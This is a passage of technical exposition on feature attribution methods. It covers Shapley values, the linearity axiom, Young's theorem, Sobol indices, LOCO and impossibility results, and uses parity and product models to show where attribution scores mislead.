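A(x) = 4x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄

with a model that contains a much larger joint term,

B(x) = A(x) + 100·x₁x₂x₃x₄.

From the baseline (−1, −1, −1, −1) to the input (1, 1, 1, 1), A rises from −10 to 10 and B from 90 to 110. The Shapley values of A are 8, 6, 4 and 2. By linearity, B's Shapley values are A's plus those of a four-way parity, which are all zero, so B has the same values as A. Integrated Gradients applied to the two formulas gives the same scores.

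For A, each feature's score equals the drop in output when we reset that feature to its baseline. Resetting x₄, which has a score of 2, lowers A from 10 to 8. The same reset lowers B from 110 to −92, a drop of 202. The score of x₁ is four times that of x₄, but resetting x₁ lowers B by 208, only slightly more. A reader could not tell from the scores alone whether they describe A or B.

Whether the parity disappears depends on the baseline, as the Shapley values of both models at the same input show.

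| Reference | Scores of A | Scores of B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (−1, −1, −1, −1) | 8, 6, 4, 2 | 8, 6, 4, 2 |
| Baseline (−1, −1, −1, 1) | 8, 6, 4, 0 | 74.7, 72.7, 70.7, 0 |
| Baseline (−1, −1, 1, 1) | 8, 6, 0, 0 | 8, 6, 0, 0 |
| Uniform background | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 29, 28, 27, 26 |

With a single baseline, a parity term of the model contributes nothing to the scores if an even number of its features differ between baseline and input. If the number is odd, the term's change is divided equally among the features that differ. With the uniform background, every parity term, taken individually, contributes to the scores, and each of the four features receives a quarter of the 100.

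Comparing several baselines would expose the joint term in B. But switching to the uniform background only moves the blind spot. Consider the model

C(x) = A(x) + 100·x₁x₂x₃x₄ − 25·(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄).

At (1, 1, 1, 1) with the uniform background, the parity term adds 25 to each of C's scores and the last term subtracts 25, so the scores are again 4, 3, 2 and 1, the same as A's. Both models return 10 at this input, but flipping x₄ lowers A's output to 8 and C's to −142.

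## The product model and the dispute over the linearity axiom

With inputs coded as −1 and 1, parity is a product, and products are also at the centre of a dispute over the linearity axiom. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, examined the model

f(x) = x₁·x₂·…·x_d

for features that are independent of one another and average zero. They found that every feature receives a Shapley value of f(x)/d, whatever its own value. They concluded that Shapley values suit additive models but not others, and they traced part of the problem to additivity, which is the linearity axiom with a = b = 1.

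### A product of three factors

Suppose there are three features and the input is (10, 0.1, 1), so the output is 1. The absent features come from the background distribution. As with parity under a uniform background, the average output is zero whenever a feature is absent. The masked game is 0 for every set of features except the full set, where it is 1, so each feature scores 1/3.

The table compares these scores with the effects of changing one feature at a time.

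| | x₁ = 10 | x₂ = 0.1 | x₃ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Output after adding 1 to the feature | 1.1 | 11 | 2 |
| Output after raising the feature by 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Output after resetting the feature to its average, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Kumar and colleagues judge the scores by whether they help a user find "which data changes produce the largest model prediction change". By that standard, the row for adding 1 counts against the scores, because adding 1 to x₂ raises the output by 10, a hundred times the effect of adding 1 to x₁.

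Equal scores for the factors of a product can be defended on the ground that the same percentage change in any factor has the same effect. In Sun and Sundararajan's spending example, where the factors were an amount, a price and an exchange rate, a 10% rise in any factor raises spending by 10%. Comparing one extra unit of the good with one extra unit of the exchange rate would make little sense. But percentages are less natural for features that average zero, because these take both positive and negative values. Analysts often rescale such features to a standard deviation of 1, so that a step of 1 means the same for each feature. Equal scores then do not show that a value of 10 is extreme while a value of 0.1 is close to average.

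The equal scores follow from symmetry and completeness, not from the linearity axiom. The three features are interchangeable in the masked game, so symmetry makes their scores equal, and completeness makes them sum to 1. Any rule with these two properties gives each feature 1/3, even if it violates linearity. The inputs (1, 1, 1) and (2, 0.5, 1) also produce the same masked game as (10, 0.1, 1), so no function of that game, linear or not, can distinguish the large factor from the small one.

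A different reference, the single baseline (1, 1, 1), does separate them. Switching x₁ to 10 adds 9 to the output if x₂ has not yet been switched and 0.9 if it has, so the Shapley value of x₁ is the average, 4.95. The value of x₂ is −4.95, and x₃ scores 0 because it does not change. If we explain the base-10 logarithm of the output instead, the model is additive and the scores are 1, −1 and 0. The scale of the output also matters in practice. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, found that the ranking of a classifier's features changed when they explained its probabilities instead of its log-odds.

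### The case against additivity

Kumar and colleagues accept that additivity seems reasonable for additive models, since the masked game of a sum of models is the sum of their masked games. In a linear model with independent features, the Shapley value of a feature is its coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its average, which agrees with the common view that large coefficients signal importance. In other cases, they argue, the sum of two games has no particular meaning. They quote the game theorists Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein, who called additivity "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two" axioms, symmetry and dummy.

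To show what the linearity axiom contributes, Kumar and colleagues introduce a comparison rule that drops it. The rule assigns zero to dummy features and splits the change in output equally among all other features. Their printed formula divides by the number of dummies, but completeness requires dividing by the number of other features. The rule satisfies the completeness, symmetry and dummy axioms.

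In the earlier additive model 2x₁ + x₂² − 3x₃, the output rises by 14 and the Shapley values are 8, 9 and −3. The rule gives the same values when applied to each term separately, but it gives each feature 14/3 when applied to the whole model. This violates linearity, and x₃ gets a positive score although it lowers the output. Kumar and colleagues agree that such scores are useless for a linear model, but they argue that Shapley values are just as uninformative for non-additive models. The two rules do return the same scores for the product model.

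This goes too far for models that are only partly non-additive. An example is x₁·x₂ + x₃ at the same input (10, 0.1, 1) and with the same kind of background distribution. The output is 2, and resetting any one feature to its average lowers it by 1. The Shapley values are 0.5, 0.5 and 1, while the comparison rule gives 2/3 to each feature. Linearity separates the additive term from the product, so the score of x₃ equals the effect of resetting it. The scores of x₁ and x₂ are each half the effect of resetting that feature, because completeness requires their scores for the product to sum to 1.

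Another example from the same paper shows that scores can be a poor guide to the effect of changing a feature even when the model is additive. The model is 2 − (x − 1)², with a single feature that follows a standard normal distribution. At x = 1 the output is 2 and the average output is 0, so the feature scores 2. The output is already at its peak, so any change in x lowers it, although someone who wanted a higher output might take the positive score as a reason to increase x. With one feature there are no joint effects, and completeness alone determines the score.

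### Young's theorem

H. Peyton Young showed in 1985 that the Shapley value can be derived without the additivity axiom. His main axiom, strong monotonicity, requires that if a feature's marginal contribution to every set is at least as large in one game as in another, its score is at least as large too. Young proved that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies strong monotonicity, completeness and symmetry. A weaker axiom called marginality can replace strong monotonicity in this result, as *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (2023) notes. Marginality requires a feature to have the same score in any two games in which its marginal contributions are the same.

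The comparison rule violates marginality. If we double the middle term of the additive model above, the output rises by 23 instead of 14, and the rule raises the score of x₁ from 14/3 to 23/3, even though x₁ contributes 8 to every set in both models.

Pintér (2008) gives a short proof of the theorem in *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value*. The proof links the game to be scored to a fully symmetric game through a chain of games, in which neighbouring games share one feature's marginal contributions. In his three-feature example, v is the game to be scored, w and z are auxiliary games, and each feature alone has a worth of 0.

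| Game | {1, 2} | {1, 3} | {2, 3} | All three | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | All features are interchangeable and score 1 each. |
| w | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | Feature 3 contributes the same as in z and scores 1. Features 1 and 2 are interchangeable and score 1.5 each. |
| v | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Feature 2 contributes the same as in w and scores 1.5. |

For instance, feature 2 adds 0 to the empty set, 3 to {1}, 2 to {3} and 2 to {1, 3} in both v and w. Similar chains determine the scores of features 1 and 3 in v, which are 1 and 0.5. All three scores are the Shapley values, and the proof never adds two games together.

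The theorem applies to rules that score every game in a sufficiently rich class. Pintér confirms it separately for monotone, convex and several other classes of games. The restriction doesn't matter for attribution, because a model can produce any masked game. Anyone who rejects additivity but keeps completeness and symmetry must therefore either reject marginality too or accept the same scores as before.

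Marginality, the idea that a feature's score should depend only on its own contributions, is easier to defend than additivity. Economists like strong monotonicity partly because it prevents a player from gaining by contributing less. That reason does not apply to features, which have no incentives, but marginality still makes sense for them.

Some accounts of the theorem in machine learning leave symmetry out of its conditions. Chen and colleagues list completeness, monotonicity and dummy as the defining axioms and treat symmetry as an additional property. But a rule that switches the features on in one fixed order and credits each with its marginal contribution also satisfies these three axioms. For the AND of two features, this rule gives the entire output to whichever feature comes second.

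Young's theorem answers the complaint that additivity is arbitrary, but it does not make the scores for parity more informative. With two inputs and the opposite baseline, each input contributes −2 or +2, depending on the other. A dummy always contributes zero, which lies between these values, so strong monotonicity cannot directly compare a parity input with a dummy. Together with completeness and symmetry, strong monotonicity still gives each parity input a score of zero, the same as a dummy.

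### Two more defences of linearity

*Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) weakens additivity in a way that bears on the objection about unrelated games. It proves that, together with completeness, symmetry and dummy, additivity determines the Shapley value even if it holds only for sums and differences of the subgames of the game being scored. In a subgame, features outside a chosen set stay absent, so only those in the set can affect the worth. For example, if v is a two-feature game whose empty set has a worth of 0, subtracting the subgames of x₁ and x₂ from v leaves the joint term of the Möbius expansion. These pieces all come from the same model, input and reference, and additivity requires only that their scores add up to the scores of the whole game.

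Chen and colleagues also make a practical argument for linearity in ensembles. A bagged ensemble averages its members' outputs and a boosted ensemble adds them, so one can explain each member separately and combine the scores in the same way.

This works only when the models are combined linearly. Chen and colleagues explained a bank model that takes the outputs of a fraud model and a credit model as inputs. They needed an approximate rule to pass scores from one model to the next, and this rule does not guarantee implementation invariance. An ensemble that sums the outputs of its members is also not necessarily additive in its features. A single decision tree that splits on two features can represent XOR, and any information missing from the tree's scores is also missing from the ensemble's.

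### Linearity without completeness

Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep linearity but reject completeness and dummy. They build their attributions from very simple models whose features each range from 0 to 1. The simplest is the indicator function of a box, which returns 1 when every feature lies in its own interval and 0 otherwise. They first decide how to score these indicators, then approximate any continuous model by a weighted sum of them and use linearity to add up the weighted scores.

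For two features, they suggest the following rule. If x₁ lies in its interval, it scores the length of the interval for x₂, and otherwise it scores 0. The score of x₂ follows the same pattern. The reason for using the other interval's length is that a condition on x₂ that nearly always holds explains little, so most of the credit should go to x₁. As the boxes shrink, the sums converge to

φ₁ = ∫₀¹ f(x₁, y) dy,

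the average output when x₁ keeps its value and the other feature varies uniformly. Statisticians know this quantity from partial dependence plots, which show it for all values of x₁.

Decision trees and random forests are constant on boxes, so linearity and the box scores are enough to compute their attributions without taking a limit. The same is true of parity if we cut each feature's range at 0.5, let values above 0.5 represent ones, and use −1 and 1 as outputs. At the input (0.8, 0.8), x₁ is in the upper half of its range. The box where both features are in the upper half has an output of 1 and adds 0.5 to the score of x₁. The box where only x₁ is in the upper half has an output of −1 and subtracts 0.5. The other two boxes add nothing, so x₁ scores 0. With more inputs, the positive and negative boxes cancel in the same way, and every feature scores 0 at every input.

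Dropping completeness and dummy is therefore not enough to make parity visible. It also allows a rule to give a nonzero score to a feature that has no effect. For the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, this rule gives x₂ a score of 0.5, the average output.

But their framework allows any other way of scoring boxes, including negative scores, as long as the score is a measure of the box. For example, feature i could score 1 if the box contains the input but not the input with feature i flipped, −1 in the opposite case, and 0 otherwise. By linearity, its score for any model that is constant on boxes is then

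φᵢ = f(x) − f(x with feature i flipped).

These are the scores given by the semivalue in the previous section that detects parity but violates completeness. They also distinguish that section's models A and B, where B is A plus a large hidden parity term. So linearity alone does not make an attribution method miss parity. But the scores do not measure the effect of changing inputs together, since flipping two inputs of parity restores the original output even though each flip has a large effect.

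### Influence

Influence, the probability that flipping an input changes the output, violates linearity. It has a simple expression in terms of the Fourier expansion. Let the inputs and outputs be −1 or 1, with all input strings equally likely. Write χ_S(x) for the product of the features in S, and c_S for its weight in the expansion of f. Flipping xᵢ reverses the sign of every term that contains it, so

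f(x) − f(x with feature i flipped) = 2 · the sum of c_S·χ_S(x) over all sets S that contain i.

If we square both sides and average over all inputs, the products of different terms average to zero. The right-hand side becomes four times the sum of the squared weights. On the left, the square is 4 when the flip changes the output and 0 when it does not, so the average is four times the influence. Therefore

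Infᵢ = the sum of c_S² over all sets S that contain i.

Banakh and Michno prove a more general formula for bits that are not equally likely to be 0 or 1.

The majority vote of three inputs, for example, has the expansion (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2. Two terms contain x₁, each with a squared weight of 1/4, so the influence of x₁ is 1/2. This is correct because x₁ decides the majority exactly when the other two inputs disagree, which happens in half of all cases. Parity has a single term, with a weight of 1, so all n of its influences are 1. Only parity and its negative have these influences, because they are the only functions whose output always reverses when any one input is flipped.

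Influence differs from the linear flip scores above because it squares them before averaging. For parity, the flip scores are 2 at half of the inputs and −2 at the other half, so they average to 0. Squaring prevents this cancellation but makes the measure nonlinear. For example, parity f and its negative −f both have influences of 1, but their sum is the zero function, whose influences are 0. The same conflict arises for any measure that is never negative, because linearity requires the score of −f to be minus the score of f, and both can be non-negative only if they are zero.

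### Sobol indices and Shapley effects

Sobol indices extend this idea to models with numerical outputs. They measure how much of the variance of the output is due to each feature when the inputs vary at random. If the features are independent, one can write the model as a sum of uncorrelated terms for single features, pairs and larger sets, and the variances of these terms add up to the variance of the output. The first-order index of a feature is the share of the variance in the term for that feature alone. The total index is the share in all terms that contain the feature.

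For uniform binary inputs, this decomposition is the same as the Fourier expansion (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2025, *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition*). The variance of each term is its squared weight. All of parity's variance is in the term for the full set of inputs, so each input has a first-order index of 0 and a total index of 1.

Shapley effects use the Shapley formula to divide the variance of the model's output among the features. The worth of a set S is the variance of the best prediction of the output from the features in S. When the features are independent, the formula splits each term's variance equally among the features in that term, so a feature's Shapley effect is never smaller than its first-order index or larger than its total index. For parity, each feature's Shapley effect is 1/n. The formula is linear in the worths,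 but the worths are quadratic in the model's output, so Shapley effects are not linear in the model.

Models A and B show how useful these measures can be. A is 4x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄, and B is A plus 100·x₁x₂x₃x₄. The two models have the same Shapley values with the opposite baseline, but under uniform inputs the variance of A is 30 and the variance of B is 10,030.

| Measure | Parity of n inputs | Model A | Model B |
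|---|---|---|---|
| First-order index | 0 | 0.533, 0.300, 0.133, 0.033 | 0.002, 0.001, 0.000, 0.000 |
| Total index | 1 | 0.533, 0.300, 0.133, 0.033 | 0.999, 0.998, 0.997, 0.997 |
| Shapley effect | 1/n | 0.533, 0.300, 0.133, 0.033 | 0.251, 0.250, 0.250, 0.249 |

For an additive model, the three measures agree. For B, the gap between the first-order and total indices shows that nearly all the variance comes from joint terms, but not which features occur together. The Shapley effects alone would not show this, because they would be almost the same for an additive model in which four features matter about equally.

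These measures do not distinguish the factors of a product either. When the features are independent and have mean zero, all the variance of the product lies in the joint term of all d features, whatever their scales. Each feature therefore has a first-order index of 0, a total index of 1 and a Shapley effect of 1/d. So giving up linearity does not remove the equal scores that Kumar and colleagues objected to.

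The indices depend on how the inputs are distributed. In two-input parity, when the probability that each bit is a one rises from 0.5 to 0.9, each bit's first-order index rises from 0 to 0.39 and its total index falls from 1 to 0.61, although flipping a bit still always reverses the output. Each bit alone then helps to predict the output because the other bit is usually a one.

Squaring also removes the sign, so a total index shows how much a loan model depends on income but not whether a higher income helps the applicant. Without linearity, an ensemble's indices also cannot be computed by averaging those of its members. Parity and its negative both have influences of 1, but the average of two copies of parity has influences of 1, while the average of parity and its negative has influences of 0.

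Finally, influence and Sobol indices describe a function's average behavior over all inputs, which can differ greatly from its behavior at the input a user wants explained. For example, the maximum of ten bits is 1 unless all of them are 0. Flipping a bit changes the output only if the other nine are 0, so each bit's influence is 1/512. But at the all-zeros input, flipping any bit changes the output. This weakness doesn't show up with parity, because flipping a bit has the same effect, apart from the sign, at every input.

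### Leaving a feature out

Statisticians often measure a feature's importance by how much worse the predictions become without it. Leave-one-covariate-out importance, or LOCO, is the increase in mean squared error when the feature is dropped and the best model is fitted to the rest. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, note that this equals the total Sobol index before division by the variance. For parity on n bits, with outputs −1 and 1 and uniform inputs, the best prediction from n − 1 bits is always 0, with a squared error of 1. With all n bits the error is 0, so each bit has a LOCO of 1. Dropping all the bits together also increases the error by exactly 1.

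Verdinelli and Wasserman recommend a version of LOCO over Shapley values, which they consider more complicated and harder to compute, with little added benefit. When the worth of a set of features is based on prediction error, the Shapley value is a weighted average of LOCO over submodels, the models that use only some of the features. Verdinelli and Wasserman see no reason to care about submodels, since most of them predict badly. Parity is an extreme case, because every submodel that lacks a bit predicts no better than chance, so adding a bit helps only if it completes the set. Each bit has a LOCO importance of 1 in the full model, which has a weight of 1/n in the average, so its Shapley value is 1/n.

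They also doubt that feature importances should add up to a fixed total, particularly when features interact. They call this requirement "additivity", but it is completeness, so their criticism differs from that of Kumar and colleagues. Parity supports this criticism. Each of the n bits is indispensable, but the total variance is only 1, so scores that satisfy completeness cannot give each bit its full importance. They also ask what a Shapley value of 7.2 would mean, whereas a LOCO value can be read directly as a loss of accuracy.

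However, LOCO can understate the importance of correlated features. Suppose the data contain a third bit that is a copy of x₁, and the outcome is the parity of x₁ and x₂. Dropping x₁ does not increase the error because the model can use the copy instead. As a result, x₁ and its copy both have a LOCO importance of 0, while x₂ keeps its importance of 1. A user could wrongly conclude that the outcome does not depend on x₁.

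Ferrere and colleagues explain that Shapley effects were introduced partly to deal with such cases, by dividing the joint contribution among the features. Here the effects are 1/6 for x₁, 1/6 for its copy and 2/3 for x₂. The copy gets credit even if the model never uses it, and one cannot tell from a value of 1/6 whether a feature's information is redundant, unique or synergistic (available only in combination). Without the copy, x₁ and x₂ would each have an effect of 1/2, so adding a column with no new information makes x₂ look more important. Kumar and colleagues show that the same problem affects the scores for a single prediction when the absent features are sampled conditional on the present ones.

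Verdinelli and Wasserman therefore consider two corrections. Normalized LOCO divides the importance by the part of the feature's variance that the other features cannot predict, so in a linear model it equals the squared coefficient. Decorrelated LOCO is the value that LOCO would have if the feature were independent of the rest. Estimating it requires evaluating the fitted model at combinations of features that rarely or never occur in the data, where its predictions are unreliable. In four simulated examples with 1,000 observations each, decorrelated LOCO was the least sensitive to correlation, but it was badly biased in the one example with large regions that contained no data. They recommend normalized LOCO, which did better than the Shapley value most of the time. For the copied bit, however, normalized LOCO is undefined, because it is zero divided by zero. In their view, the importance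 of a feature that the others determine completely cannot be estimated from the data.

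## The theorem that complete and linear scores can mislead about a model's behaviour

Young's theorem and related results determine which scores a method must return to satisfy certain axioms, but not what a user may conclude from those scores. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that if a method is complete and, in a weak sense, linear, its scores can be no better than random guessing as evidence of how a model behaves near the input. The theorem covers Integrated Gradients and SHAP methods, which explain predictions with Shapley values.

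### Two hypotheses and a set of scores

Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan applicant, who wants to know whether a slightly higher income would have raised the model's output. The first hypothesis is that it would not have, and the second is that it would. The applicant sees only the scores and needs a rule for choosing between the hypotheses, such as picking the second whenever income has a positive score. Statisticians call any such rule a test, and a test can include randomness.

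Let t(s) be the probability that a test chooses the second hypothesis when the scores are s. Two quantities measure how reliable the test is:

- specificity, the smallest value of 1 − t(s) among all models for which the first hypothesis is true;
- sensitivity, the smallest value of t(s) among all models for which the second is true.

Both are worst-case probabilities of a correct answer. A user who ignores the scores and chooses the second hypothesis with probability 0.3 has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7. Guessing in this way always gives two numbers that sum to 1. The theorem states that no test based on the scores can do better:

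specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A test with a sensitivity of 0.9, for example, has a specificity of at most 0.1.

To prove this, it is enough to find two models with the same scores s, one satisfying each hypothesis. The test chooses the second hypothesis with probability t(s) for both models, so its sensitivity is at most t(s) and its specificity is at most 1 − t(s).

### Bending the model away from the input

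A model with one feature is enough to show how such pairs arise. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and suppose the user cares about the model's behavior between 0.9 and 1.1. Completeness makes the score equal to the output at 1 minus the output at 0. We can fix the model between 0.9 and 1.1, choose any output at 0, and join the two parts with a straight line.

| Behavior near the input | Output at 0 | Output at 0.9 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.1 | Score |
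|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | −5 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Falling | −5 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | 5 |
| Flat | −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Rising | 5 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | −5 |
| Rising | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

The first three models have the same score and the same output at the input, so knowing the output as well would not help the user. The three rising models are identical near the input, yet their scores are 5, −5 and 0.

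With several features, we can bend an additive model in each feature separately. For this step, Bilodeau and colleagues need their version of linearity, which requires each feature of an additive model to get the score that its one-feature function would get alone. Completeness then determines that score, as in the table. Their version is much weaker than the linearity axiom because it does not constrain models with joint terms. Every method that satisfies linearity, completeness and dummy also satisfies this weaker condition, but so do some methods that violate linearity.

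The proof also needs two assumptions. First, the class of possible models must be rich enough to contain the bent ones. If the user knew that the model was linear, a score of 5 over a distance of 1 would imply a slope of 5 everywhere. But a small neural network can already bend. The first model in the table is

(49x − 40·ReLU(x − 0.9))/9 − 5,

which has a single ReLU unit. Second, the baseline or background distribution must lie at least partly outside the region the user cares about. If all reference inputs lay between 0.9 and 1.1, bending the model elsewhere would leave its scores unchanged.

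Completeness is more responsible than linearity for this failure. Suppose a method scores each feature by the output with that feature slightly raised minus the output with it slightly lowered. For the models in the table, this is the output at 1.1 minus the output at 0.9, which gives 0.2 for the rising models, −0.2 for the falling one and 0 for the flat one. The method satisfies the full linearity axiom and the dummy axiom and separates the hypotheses perfectly, but it violates completeness. The gradient is also linear and also violates completeness. Bilodeau and colleagues show that it can pass a test of this kind, in which the user must decide whether small changes to a feature have a large or a small effect on the output.

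### What the theorem covers for parity

The theorem is about continuous inputs, where the model can behave nonlinearly between the baseline and the input. If a model has a single binary feature, with baseline 0 and input 1, completeness makes the feature's score equal to the effect of flipping it, which fully describes how the output depends on that feature. If the feature has a third possible value, the score still compares only two outputs and doesn't constrain the output at the third value. Bilodeau and colleagues say that their results extend to discrete inputs with more than a few values, which excludes the bits of a parity function.

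The scores fail on parity for a different reason than on the models in the proof. Those models are additive, with no joint terms, so their scores describe the masked game completely and mislead only about values that the game never uses. For parity, the masked game with the opposite baseline contains every flip, but the method loses this information when it condenses the game into n scores.

The reasoning about tests still applies because it requires only two models with equal scores, such as the earlier models A and B. They have the same Shapley values with the opposite baseline, although B contains a large four-way parity that makes it far more sensitive to x₄. A test that uses only these scores cannot distinguish A from B, so its specificity and sensitivity for telling a small effect of x₄ from a large one again sum to at most 1.

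### Recourse and spurious features

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two tasks for which people use attribution scores. The first is recourse, where someone wants to know which way to change a feature to get a better outcome. *InstaSHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) restates the hypotheses as a comparison between the average output when the feature increases slightly and the average output when it decreases slightly. The first two rows of the table are a counterexample, because the two models have equal scores but the advice for them should be opposite.

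The second task is to find out whether a model relies on a spurious feature, such as a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray. This means distinguishing a model that ignores small changes to the feature from one that responds to them by at least some minimum amount. The feature can score 5 when the model does not respond, as in the third row, and 0 when it does, as in the last. The dummy axiom does not help, because it guarantees a score of 0 only for features that have no effect anywhere. For both tasks, the sum of specificity and sensitivity is at most 1.

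Such failures also occur in ordinary models. With a baseline of 0, the quadratic 3x − x² has a score of 2 at x = 2, although its slope there is −1.

### Querying the model

Bilodeau and colleagues propose defining the task first and then evaluating the model on inputs relevant to it. For recourse, one draws random values of the feature on either side of its current value, averages the outputs on each side and compares the averages. If outputs lie between 0 and 1 and the true averages differ by at least 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, guarantees that 1,200 samples on each side identify the side with the higher average with a probability of at least 95%. Smaller differences require more samples. Bilodeau and colleagues found that repeated evaluation can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex.

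For parity, two evaluations are enough to show that the output depends on a given feature at a given input. Three-input parity returns 1 at (1, 1, 1) and −1 at (−1, 1, 1), so its output at (1, 1, 1) depends on x₁. Checking 101 features takes 102 evaluations, one at the original input and one for each flip.

However, single flips cannot distinguish parity from a model that returns 1 at this input and −1 everywhere else, because any single flip changes both outputs to −1. A double flip distinguishes them, because it returns parity to 1 and leaves the other model at −1. In general, a user has to know which combinations of flips to test, and n binary features have 2ⁿ − 1 of them. The user also has to decide which changes are realistic. For example, an applicant may plausibly have a higher income only with a different job, in which case the model's response to a change in income alone is not relevant.

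### Shapley residuals

Users who want to keep their Shapley values can at least check how much joint behavior the scores hide. Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Residuals*, compare two models of three independent features that average zero:

f₁ = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and f₂ = x₁ + 2·x₂·x₃.

At the input (1, 1, 1), f₁ and f₂ both return 3, and every feature has a Shapley value of 1 for both functions. But raising x₂ to 1.5 increases the output of f₁ to 3.5 and the output of f₂ to 4.

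The functions f₁ and f₂ differ in the marginal contributions that the Shapley value averages. In the masked game of f₁, x₂ contributes 1 to every set of features. In the game of f₂, it contributes 2 if x₃ is present and 0 if it is not. The residual measures this inconsistency.

1. Picture the sets of features as the corners of a cube, with an edge wherever two sets differ by one feature. Label each edge that adds feature i with i's marginal contribution, and label all other edges 0.
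2. Look for a game whose own marginal contributions match these labels. If feature i always contributes the same amount, an exact match exists. Otherwise, take the closest game by least squares.
3. The value of this closest game for the full set, less its value for the empty set, is the Shapley value of feature i. The mismatch that remains on the edges is the residual.

The residuals are zero for all features exactly when the masked game is additive. To make features comparable, Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues divide the length of the residual by the length of the vector of contributions. If we use the labels from the first step as that vector, the ratio is 0 for all three features of f₁, and 0, 0.5 and 0.5 for the features of f₂. The residual for a set of features is the sum of its members' residuals. The residuals of x₂ and x₃ sum to zero, so these two features interact only with each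 other.

For parity with the opposite baseline, the same calculation gives every feature a relative residual of √(1 − 1/n). This is 0.71 for two inputs and 0.995 for 101, close to the maximum of 1. The residuals also distinguish model A, where they are all zero, from model B, where they are about 0.87 for each of its four features.

Another example from the same paper bears directly on discrimination. A university admits applicants if g + d − 2·d·g is positive, where g is −1 for men and 1 for women, and d is 1 or −1 for the two departments. A woman who applies to department 1 gets an output of 0 and is rejected. If g and d each average zero and are independent, both have a Shapley value of 0 for her, so neither sex nor department appears to matter. But if her sex is changed in the input, the output rises to 2 and she would be admitted. The relative residual of each feature is 0.71.

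Residuals are harder to interpret when the game draws absent features from inputs that share the present features' values, because the game then mixes the model's behavior with correlations in the data. For the linear model 3x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1), with standard normal features whose correlation is α, the scores are 3 − α and 1 + α. The scores get closer as α grows, and the residuals are proportional to α even though the model has no joint term. A large residual is therefore a reason not to read the scores as effects of changing a feature, but the user cannot tell from it whether the model or the data is responsible.

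Computing residuals exactly also requires all 2ⁿ values of the masked game. Residuals cannot detect the bent models in the impossibility proof, because those models are additive and have residuals of zero. Detecting them requires a query near the input.

### Is a single score the wrong thing to test?

Enouen and Liu object that the tests treat a Shapley value as a measure of the function's slope when it measures the function's height. Their example is cos(2πx₁) + sin(2πx₂), with both features uniform between −1 and 1. At x₁ = 1/4, the score of x₁ is zero, although the output is falling most steeply there as x₁ increases. They think this does not make x₁ unimportant, just as a cosine still depends on its argument where it crosses zero. To judge whether a feature matters overall, they recommend the variance of its scores across inputs. For questions about small changes, they recommend tracing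 the scores as the feature varies and the others stay fixed. They say that all of the tests in the impossibility paper become easy this way.

This is correct, but Enouen and Liu concede the main point when they say that their argument does not conflict with a theorem about scores at a single input. It is also unsurprising that the trace succeeds, given completeness. With a fixed reference, the scores at each input sum to the output there minus a constant, so anyone who has the scores at two inputs can subtract one total from the other to get the change in output. For parity with a uniform background, flipping one feature changes every score from f(x)/n to −f(x)/n, so the total changes by 2, as the output does. The trace works because it contains the model's outputs, which one can get with far less computation by evaluating the model.

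Their other objection matters more for parity. They argue that the real limitation of SHAP is its treatment of joint effects, and that no theorem about changes to one feature at a time can show this. They prove that when the user may see the whole trace, SHAP succeeds at every hypothesis test within a class of models if and only if the class is free of interactions. Interactions here include redundancy between correlated features as well as joint terms in the model.

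They derive a practical check from this, which is to train an additive model on the same data and see whether it matches the original model. If it does, the user can generally trust the SHAP scores. The table shows three of their comparisons.

| Task and measure | Additive model | Unrestricted network | Model with some joint terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly bicycle rentals, error | 17.4% | 6.59% | 6.23% |
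| Forest cover type, accuracy | 72.4% | 80.4% | 82.2% |
| Bird species in photographs, accuracy | 33.2% | 65.0% | 46.8% |

On the first two tasks, a limited number of joint terms closed the gap, with 20 groups of up to three features for the rentals and 50 groups of up to five for the forests. For the photographs, terms covering blocks of 3 × 3 neighbouring image patches closed less than half of the gap. Enouen and Liu acknowledge that a better additive architecture might do better. Equal accuracy is also weaker evidence than equal predictions, since two models can make the same number of errors on different inputs. Parity would clearly fail the check, because single bits of a uniform input give an additive model no information about the parity.

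### Simple models and informative scores

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) cite the impossibility theorem to support the broader conjecture that explanations of individual predictions can be useful at every input only if the model is already simple. They start from what the user knows about the model, for instance that it is a decision tree. The prediction rules out some trees, and the explanation may rule out more. They call an explanation informative if there is a positive probability that the remaining models can label a random sample of inputs in fewer ways than before.

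By this definition, SHAP scores are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth and informative for shallow ones. The shallowest tree has a single split and uses only one feature. A nonzero score identifies that feature, so the user learns that no other feature can change the output. A deep tree can compute parity or fit any labels on a sample, and in either case still have the required scores.

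This result also applies to gradients, although they pass the local test of Bilodeau and colleagues. A gradient fixes the slope at one point, but a differentiable function can behave in any way at a finite number of other points. A gradient becomes informative if the user knows that the model's gradients and curvature are small, and the same kind of knowledge makes complete scores informative. In the one-feature example, suppose the slope can change by at most 1 per unit of x. A score of 5 over a distance of 1 means an average slope of 5, so the slope at the input must lie between 4.5 and 5.5. This excludes all the bent models with a score of 5. An explanation could therefore be useful if it came with a guarantee about the model's smoothness, as Günther and colleagues suggest.

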